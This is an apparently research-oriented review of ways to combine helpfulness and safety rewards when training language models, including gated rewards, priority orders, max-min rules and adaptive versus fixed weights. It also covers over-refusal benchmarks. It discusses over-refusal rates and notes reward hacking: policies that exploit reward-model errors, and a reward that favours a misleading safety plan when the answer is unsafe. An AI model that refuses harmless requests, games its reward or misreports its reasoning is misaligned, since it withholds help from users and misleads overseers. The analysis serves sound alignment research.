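No weighted sum of plan correctness and answer safety can produce this table. Compared with getting both wrong, a correct plan alone loses points and so does a safe answer alone, so both weights would have to be negative. Getting both right would then lose the most points, when it should gain 2. Writing q for a correct plan and s for a safe answer, each 0 or 1, the table equals

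4.5 · q · s − 2q − 0.5s

The product term acts as a gate. Jampani and colleagues add five ordinary weighted rewards to it, for safety, secrecy, plan quality, usefulness and format, so the whole objective is a sum.

They compared the gate with a weighted sum of the same five rewards on Qwen2.5-3B. Attack success was 24.0% with the sum and 11.6% with the gate, and over-refusal was 11.0% with the sum and 2.0% with the gate. The gate's figures average three runs, which varied little, while the sum has only one result. That result may understate what a sum can do, because training on it barely changed the model's rates from before reinforcement learning, which were 26.7% attack success and 10.0% over-refusal. The harmless prompts came from an ordinary chat dataset, so the 2.0% is only weak evidence of how often the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

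The base reward also has a flaw. A policy that complies with a harmful request loses 2 points if its plan correctly labels the request harmful, but none if the plan calls it benign. When the plan is wrong, an unsafe answer even scores 0.5 more than a safe one. The other five rewards may outweigh both incentives. But the plan is meant to help developers find out why a model failed, and the gate by itself favors a misleading plan whenever the answer is unsafe.

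### Priority orders

Some developers want safety to take priority over helpfulness. If helpfulness only broke ties between safety scores, it would almost never matter, because two responses rarely get exactly the same score. A refusal with a safety score of 0.99 would rank above an excellent answer with a score of 0.98. A workable version treats all responses above a safety threshold as equally safe and picks the most helpful of them.

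Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studies when other rules can achieve the same priority. In a small simulated world, an agent can pursue its own task or bring water to people who ask for it. Bringing water earns 3 points. If neglecting a request carries a penalty of 10, the agent scores more by neglecting it when its own task is worth more than 13 points. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is 1,003. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty.

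Multiplication fails in the same way unless the factor is exactly zero. When Balogh halved the value of harmful actions, a single reward of 36 was enough to make harm worthwhile. Multiplying by 0.01 instead raised that threshold to 3,391. A veto has no such threshold because it removes harmful actions from the choice.

If values are bounded, a large enough penalty works as a veto. Balogh proves that when every value lies between −M and M, any penalty above 2M keeps all forbidden actions below all permitted ones. OpenAI's helpfulness score can't exceed 1, so a response with safety score s can't get a reward above s. The mildly unsafe answer could therefore never outscore a safe answer with a helpfulness score above 0.7.

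A developer can prioritize safety over helpfulness with a single bounded reward, such as 1 + h for responses above the safety threshold and s for those below it. With a threshold of 0.8, the four answers score 0 (unsafe), 0.7 (mildly unsafe), 1.1 (flat refusal) and 1.6 (partial). Unlike the simple gate, this reward still rises as an unsafe policy becomes less unsafe.

Reinforcement learning maximises the *average* reward, so a rule that ranks safe responses above unsafe ones doesn't necessarily rank safer policies above riskier ones. The same is true of gates and products. Suppose the policy can either attempt a full answer or always give the safe partial answer. The full answer is usually safe, with h = 1 and s = 1, but sometimes includes a dangerous detail that reduces s to 0. Attempting it has the higher average reward if it goes wrong less than 40% of the time under the product, or less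 than 20% of the time under the priority reward.

Balogh avoids this problem by applying the veto when the agent acts, after its policy has ranked the actions. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a separate filter that blocks unsafe responses, and it is only as good as its classifier. Balogh's guarantees assume a finite world where the consequences of actions are known, and conversation doesn't meet those conditions.

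### SAFE-PRO: a sum that works like a priority order

A weighted sum can also put safety first if its other terms are small enough. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, use such a sum to train SAFE-PRO, a method for models that take images as well as text. In their main example, a photograph shows bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner, and the user asks the model to follow the instructions on the labels. Using either product alone is harmless, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. The model can ask whether the user plans to mix them before it answers.

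The reward is

1.0 · safety + 0.2 · helpfulness − 0.3 · over-refusal + 0.05 · efficiency

Safety is 0 or 1, helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, and over-refusal is 1 if the model refused a harmless request. The efficiency term rewards asking fewer questions and adds at most 0.075 points. The worst safe response therefore scores 0.7 and the best unsafe one 0.275, so for single responses the plain sum already ranks every safe response above every unsafe one.

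The over-refusal penalty applies only to harmless requests, so it discourages needless refusals without encouraging unsafe answers to harmful ones. Lowering the safety weight would encourage those unsafe answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the penalty, over-refusal on MOSSBench, a test of harmless requests that look unsafe, rose from 19.7% to 33.5%. Attack success on their own test dialogues also rose slightly, from 15.8% to 18.0%, so the penalty apparently didn't reduce safety. Removing the helpfulness reward instead raised over-refusal only to 21.2%.

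Both the weights and the option to ask questions contributed to the low refusal rate. Without that option, over-refusal was 35.2% and attack success 38.5%. Safe-completion training likewise gave GPT-5 an option between complying and refusing. In both projects, part of the improvement may have come from teaching the policy a better kind of response, which any reasonable reward could then favour.

In early experiments, Cai and colleagues gave safety and over-refusal nearly equal weights, and the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. They report this in one sentence, without data. A possible explanation is that near-equal weights give refusing and answering similar average rewards when a request is ambiguous. If a request is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and only a harmless answer counts as helpful, then under the final weights refusing earns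 0.85 on average and answering earns 0.6, ignoring efficiency. With an over-refusal weight of 1, refusing earns 0.5 and answering still earns 0.6. The smaller gap would make it easier for noise in a batch of prompts to push the policy either way.

### Rewarding the worst score

Another rule, called max-min, judges a response by its lower score:

r = min(h, s)

In the example with (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), it picks the compromise, (4, 4). It also gives the four answers about the same rewards as the product does: 0 for the unsafe answer, 0.1 for the flat refusal, 0.6 for the partial answer and 0.7 for the mildly unsafe one.

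But max-min ignores the higher of the two scores. An answer with 0.6 on both scores ties with one that has 0.6 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, although the second is clearly better. On a harmful request, max-min can even rank the worse answer higher. A flat refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, while a mostly unsafe and barely useful answer with 0.2 on both scores gets 0.2. Multiplying the scores ranks these two answers correctly, giving 0.1 for the refusal and 0.04 for the other answer. Max-min also requires the two scores to share a scale, since halving every safety score could make safety the lower score on most prompts.

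The Tchebycheff rule, named after the Russian mathematician, adds weights and measures each score's distance from an ideal value. It minimises

max(w · (h* − h), (1 − w) · (s* − s))

where h* and s* are the best values available for each score. In the three-response example both are 10. The compromise falls short by 6 on each score, and each extreme falls short by 10 on one of them. The compromise wins for any w between 0.375 and 0.625, and outside that range one of the extremes wins.

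With suitable weights, this rule can reach every Pareto optimal point, including those in dents. For example, weights of 3/11 on helpfulness and 8/11 on safety reach a point that falls short of the ideal by 8 on helpfulness and 3 on safety, because they make the two weighted shortfalls equal. Any point that scored lower on the rule would be closer to the ideal on both scores, and then the chosen point wouldn't be Pareto optimal.

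A smooth version replaces the maximum with an approximation that gives the better score a little influence, which breaks ties like the one between the two answers with h = 0.6. Jiang and colleagues used it in *GraphAllocBench* to train policies on problems whose fronts have dents, in which the policies allocated resources such as food and labour in a simulated city. A dialogue model would also need sensible ideal values for each prompt, because the most helpful available response to the serial-killer question may be one that training should not aim for.

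Developers can also choose a target region, such as average helpfulness of at least 0.6 and average safety of at least 0.9. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) reviews a 1956 theorem about reaching such a region in a repeated game. After each round, the player finds the point in the region nearest to the average so far and steers the average towards it. If helpfulness is 0.02 short and safety is 0.1 short, helpfulness gets 17% of the weight in the next round and safety gets 83%. The average is certain to approach the region if the player can always find a strategy that does well enough for the current weights. This method is again an adaptive weighted sum, and its guarantee again covers only the average.

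### What the laboratories disclose

OpenAI has published the most specific recent account. Its system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model, describes safe-completions as maximising helpfulness "subject to the safety policy's constraints". The published reward is less strict than this wording suggests, because enough extra helpfulness can offset a mild violation.

OpenAI's current method is less clear. In December 2025, *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely unchanged. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, still has a section called "Safe Completions". But the Astra card's training section explains reinforcement learning only in general terms and gives no reward formula, so OpenAI may have kept the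 name but changed how it calculates the reward.

Yuan and colleagues, citing the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, report that Anthropic preferred responses that both complied with its policy and were more helpful, without explicitly optimising a combined score. This resembles a priority order built into the choice of training data. Google DeepMind explained how it added Sparrow's scores in 2022, but comparable formulas for current Claude and Gemini models don't appear to be public.

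The GPT-6 Astra card includes a chart that plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra does better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures in OpenAI's tests, but the chart doesn't show how many needless refusals OpenAI would accept to prevent one more unsafe answer.

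## Whether adaptive weights beat well-chosen fixed ones

An adaptive rule can outperform fixed weights because changing the weights during training helps, or because the researchers compared it with poor fixed weights. Safe RLHF, GAPO's preference-based variant and Lu and colleagues' gradient rule each did better than fixed weighted sums in most of the tests their inventors ran. The table shows how each team made its comparison.

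| | Dai and colleagues: Safe RLHF | Li and colleagues: GAPO | Lu and colleagues: gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Alpaca-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B in the main tests |
| Task | Ordinary and harmful requests | Ordinary and harmful requests | Mathematics, with rewards for correct, short and clear answers |
| Fixed weights tried | Seven | None against GAPO, four against P-GAPO | Three |
| Tuning of the adaptive side | Limit, starting λ and λ's learning rate, chosen for each round | Two values of p | Learning rate and its schedule, μ, clipping |
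| Tuning of the fixed side | Only ν | No separate tuning reported | No separate tuning reported |
| Repeated runs | None reported | None reported | Three for some REINFORCE runs, keeping the fastest |
| Judge | GPT-4 | The reward and cost models from training, and GPT-4o on 212 prompts | Automatic checks |
| Over-refusal test | None | None | Not relevant |

Dai and colleagues used human judges only to compare the models from their three training rounds with one another and with the original model. They used only GPT-4 to compare adaptive weights with fixed ones.

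### Too few weights and too little tuning

The sweep of seven weights is the most thorough of the three, but it has wide gaps among the moderate values.

The earlier example about burglars and locks shows how such gaps can make an adaptive rule look better than it is. Suppose the developer wants an average cost of at most 0. The best policy that meets this limit comes from a fixed weight of 0.663. It refuses 11% of the time and has an average helpfulness of 2.28. Of the seven weights in the sweep, the smallest that meets the limit is 1, and its policy refuses 24.5% of the time and has an average helpfulness of 1.45. An adaptive rule that settled near 0.663 would seem to beat every fixed weight in the sweep that meets the limit, but its advantage would come only from finding a better constant.

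Training settings other than the weights can also be tuned. Lu and colleagues chose a falling learning rate and no clipping for their gradient rule, and used the same settings for the fixed weights in that experiment. In their hypervolume rule experiment, they ran fixed weights with ordinary clipping and a constant learning rate. The next table compares the two experiments using the efficiency-focused weights (0.25 on accuracy, 0.375 each on brevity and clarity). Each cell gives accuracy, tokens per response and clarity.

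| Algorithm | Gradient rule | Fixed weights, the rule's settings | Fixed weights, ordinary settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 650, 98.0% | 83.5%, 842, 95.0% | 83.7%, 650, 97.0% |
| REINFORCE | 80.2%, 1,202, 86.8% | 75.5%, 1,361, 82.5% | 77.8%, 676, 98.5% |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 701, 98.0% | 83.0%, 824, 94.0% | 83.0%, 565, 96.7% |

When the fixed weights are trained with ordinary settings, the adaptive rule's advantage almost vanishes with GRPO. With RLOO, the fixed weights are ahead on accuracy and length and slightly behind on clarity. The adaptive rule keeps a clear lead in accuracy only with REINFORCE, and its responses there are nearly twice as long. Picking one of three fixed weightings after seeing the results favours the fixed side a little. Even so, the training settings seem to have mattered about as much as the adaptive rule.

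These figures also average all the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front, which can mislead. Suppose one run's front has a single checkpoint with 84% accuracy and 650 tokens, and another's has an identical checkpoint plus one with 78% accuracy and 400 tokens. The second run offers an extra choice, yet its average accuracy is lower, at 81%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a better average doesn't guarantee a better front, and they plot the full fronts as well. Selecting a front from many checkpoints also favors those that scored well by chance, so noisy runs can look better than they are.

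PAMA's very low scores in the same paper are weak evidence about adaptive weights in general. Lu and colleagues ran it with the hyperparameters from the original PAMA paper, which covered tasks such as producing positive and long text, and many of its responses probably hit the length cap before reaching an answer.

### Scores from the reward model used in training

Li and colleagues took most of their scores from the same reward and cost models they used to train the policies. Judging by the models' names, they are the first-round models that Dai and colleagues built from Alpaca-7B responses. Mistral-7B writes differently from Alpaca-7B, so the models may score its responses less accurately than their published accuracy suggests.

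A policy that exploits a reward model's errors keeps gaining points after its responses have stopped improving. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain of g points on the reward model corresponds to a true gain of g − g²/10, and that rule A raises the score twice as fast as rule B.

| | A: reward-model gain | A: true gain | B: reward-model gain | B: true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through training | 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.6 |
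| At the end | 8 | 1.6 | 4 | 2.4 |

The reward model scores A higher at both points, but A is actually better halfway through and worse at the end. The reward model therefore overrates A's final policy. But human judges who saw only the final policies would underrate rule A, whose only problem was that training should have stopped earlier. To separate the quality of a weighting rule from the amount of optimisation, researchers would have to compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model, or judge several checkpoints from each run.

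In the GAPO paper's appendix, the helpfulness reward includes the KL penalty with its usual sign, but the harmlessness reward includes it with the opposite sign, which rewards the policy for moving away from the starting model. With a weight of one half on each reward, the two terms cancel, leaving no KL penalty. Dai and colleagues use the same signs correctly, because their second score is a cost that training minimises, so this may be an error in the write-up that never affected the code. If the formulas are accurate, though, the GAPO policy was unusually free to exploit the reward models that were then used to evaluate it.

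The check with GPT-4o avoids this problem but has others. With 129 helpfulness prompts and 83 harmlessness prompts, chance can move a win rate near 50% by about 9 and 11 percentage points, respectively. GPT-4o also compared each policy with the starting model, not with the other policies. Dai and colleagues did the same in their sweep. Two policies that both beat a weak model nine times in ten could still differ a lot.

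Both teams also told the judge of harmlessness to favour a response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information". A flat refusal could therefore lose on harmlessness to a safe answer that is more useful. High safety weights tend to produce refusals, so the harmlessness scores at those weights may be too low.

### The earlier dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers who train one network on several tasks had a similar debate in 2022. Many had proposed ways to adapt task weights or combine task gradients, including MGDA and PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of gradients. Two teams then tested the simple weighted sum more fairly.

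Kurin and colleagues gave every task a weight of 1 rather than tuning the weights, and they tuned the regularisation, which limits overfitting, for all the methods. On two image datasets, with ten runs per method on one and three on the other, the methods' confidence intervals largely overlapped. Overlap with three runs doesn't rule out a modest difference in performance. On the dataset with 40 tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum.

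Kurin and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, on which earlier papers had reported that PCGrad beat equal weights. After the team stored more past experience for training, regularised the policy and changed how they normalised the rewards, equal weights did about as well as the specialised methods. With 50 tasks, a run with equal weights took roughly 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and another gradient method took more than a week. A method called IMTL crashed in every run, and the team suspect this was because nothing limited the size of its weights.

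They suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by preventing overfitting. MGDA, for example, can stop at any point where no small step improves every task, even if the total loss could still fall a long way. In one test without regularisation, stopping training on the plain sum of the losses earlier was enough to match the specialised methods. With an imperfect reward model, a gradient rule that slows training could similarly leave the policy less time to exploit the model's errors, and a fixed-weight run could get the same benefit by stopping sooner.

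Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues at Google (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, did tune the weights. In their main experiments, they trained one network to translate English into two languages. They set the weights by changing each language's share of the training examples, much as a prompt mix sets a hidden weight in RLHF. For each front, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine shares and six learning rates. They chose a small network so that the languages would compete for capacity, which gave the adaptive methods a problem to fix.

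For French and Chinese, every adaptive method only matched the trade-offs already reached with fixed weights. In most of the adaptive runs, the weights barely changed during training. For French and Romanian, which had far less data, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages at once. The adaptive methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse.

The same experiments show that the choice of learning rates can easily distort a comparison. Researchers often try only three rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated many such searches and found that the choice of rates changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. Most of the studies on dialogue models don't repeat runs with new seeds, and doing so would still miss this larger source of error.

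They also collected published error rates on the 40-task dataset, where MGDA's ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%. In their own tests, the weighted sum had an error rate of 9.23%, PCGrad 9.35% and MGDA 9.53%. MGDA's results therefore varied far more between papers than the three methods' results did in these tests.

The two teams reached different results on a dataset of street scenes, where one task's loss was about ten times as large as the other's. Kurin and colleagues found that no method clearly beat equal weights. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models gave the task with the larger loss a weight below 0.2. One reason may be that Kurin's team picked a separate checkpoint for each measure, which hides any trade-off between tasks. Xin's result is the better guide for a developer who has to release a single model, and it means fixed weights need tuning.

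In 2023, Hu and colleagues answered Xin and colleagues with their proof that weighted sums can miss balanced solutions. Xin and colleagues had relied partly on a theorem that no method can beat well-chosen fixed weights trained to convergence when the losses are convex. The theorem doesn't cover Hu's counterexample, whose problem isn't convex. But the counterexample needs at least three tasks, so it doesn't settle the question for two objectives such as helpfulness and safety.

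### How far the finding carries over

The lesson about tuning applies almost completely to dialogue models. Dialogue experiments also have learning rates to tune, and researchers are just as tempted to put more work into the new method than into the baseline. The duality argument supports the same conclusion, since in theory a fixed weight can match the best policy under a limit.

The claim that adaptation never helps is harder to apply to dialogue models. Xin and colleagues studied supervised learning, where the training examples don't depend on what the network does, and left reinforcement learning as an open question. A dialogue model trains on its own responses. If a high safety weight early in training teaches it to refuse, it will rarely produce the careful partial answers that a lower weight could reward later. The order of the weights could therefore matter, and adapting them could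 help or hurt.

The robot tasks are a closer comparison, but their rewards were reliable, with no learned reward model to exploit. Each task also had its own goal, so no single action had to satisfy two conflicting rewards, as a response to the serial-killer question must. Both teams tested methods that balance tasks rather than a Lagrange multiplier that enforces a limit, so their results are stronger evidence against GAPO and Lu's gradient rule than against Safe RLHF.

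### Measuring needless refusals

A policy can score almost perfectly on safety by refusing most prompts, as the safety-only model in the GAPO experiments did. Any comparison of weighting rules therefore needs to test for over-refusal.

XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts that a model might mistake for dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Some of the safe prompts use words like "kill" in a harmless sense, as in the Linux example. OR-Bench, from 2024, uses language models to write about 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, and has a subset of roughly 1,000 hard ones. It also includes 600 toxic prompts so that a model can't do well by answering everything. MOSSBench, which Cai and colleagues used for SAFE-PRO, extends the idea to images.

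Ordinary helpfulness prompts are a poor test for exaggerated safety, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Li and colleagues took their 129 helpfulness prompts from a set chosen to avoid eliciting harmful content, and even a very cautious model may answer nearly all of them. They argue that Safe RLHF often leads to exaggerated safety, but their experiments included no test designed to detect it. Dai and colleagues built their evaluation set from safety categories, public datasets and red-teaming prompts, and they didn't report refusals of harmless requests separately either.

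A fair test would adjust the fixed weight ν until both policies had the same rate of unsafe responses, then compare how often they refuse harmless prompts that sound alarming. Suppose a fixed weight gives 98% safe responses and refuses 20% of these prompts, while an adaptive rule gives 96% safe responses and refuses 4%. Many developers would prefer the adaptive rule, but a slightly smaller fixed weight might have matched it on both measures.

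### Comparisons by other teams in 2026

He et al.'s comparison of SAW with Lu's gradient rule is a useful outside test of Lu's rule. But He's team had its own method to promote, and its fixed-weight baseline used equal weights rather than tuned ones.

Other results from 2026 conflict, as Xin and colleagues would predict. DVAO beat GDPO by a wide margin in Jiang and colleagues' experiments but lost to it in the paper on SA-MRPO. The two teams used different models, which may explain part of the reversal, but when such a large gap reverses in another laboratory, it probably reflects the set-up more than the weighting rules. In both papers the team's own method performed best, and neither team tested safety.

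A more convincing comparison would come from a team with no method of its own. The team would allow the same number of training runs for fixed and adaptive weights, and could use them to try more values of ν or to tune the adaptive rule's settings. It would also record the weights during training to check that the adaptive ones changed enough to differ in practice from fixed ones.

### The case for each side

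The best argument for adaptive weights is that finding a good fixed weight can take many training runs. Xin and colleagues admit that their own grid search takes too much computation for routine use, even though their translation models had only 120 million parameters. Safe RLHF's prompts and scoring models changed in each of its three rounds, so repeating the seven-weight sweep every time would take 21 training runs instead of three. A Lagrange multiplier can also adjust if the policy becomes more harmful halfway through a run, whereas someone would have to notice the problem and change a fixed weight by hand.

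Adaptive weights save less tuning than they seem to, because someone still has to choose the adaptive rule's settings. Li and colleagues ran Safe RLHF on a different model with the same limit, starting λ and learning rate for λ that Dai and colleagues had used in their first round. The limit was too loose to improve safety.

A fixed weight is easier to understand and check. A developer can publish it, and another team with the same data and reward models can repeat the run. If the policy refuses too much, the developer can lower ν and measure the effect. With an adaptive rule, the final balance depends on the whole course of training, so two runs with identical settings can end with different weights, and it is harder to tell what caused a bad result.

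Fixed weights also avoid the computation of a separate gradient for each objective, which leaves time for other improvements. Ten runs with Lu and colleagues' gradient rule take about as long as 17 with their method that needs no separate gradients. In the translation experiments, separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues used the same training time for a network four times as deep, with fixed weights, and it improved both languages across the whole front. A Lagrange multiplier adds little computation, because it is a single number updated from safety scores that training computes anyway.
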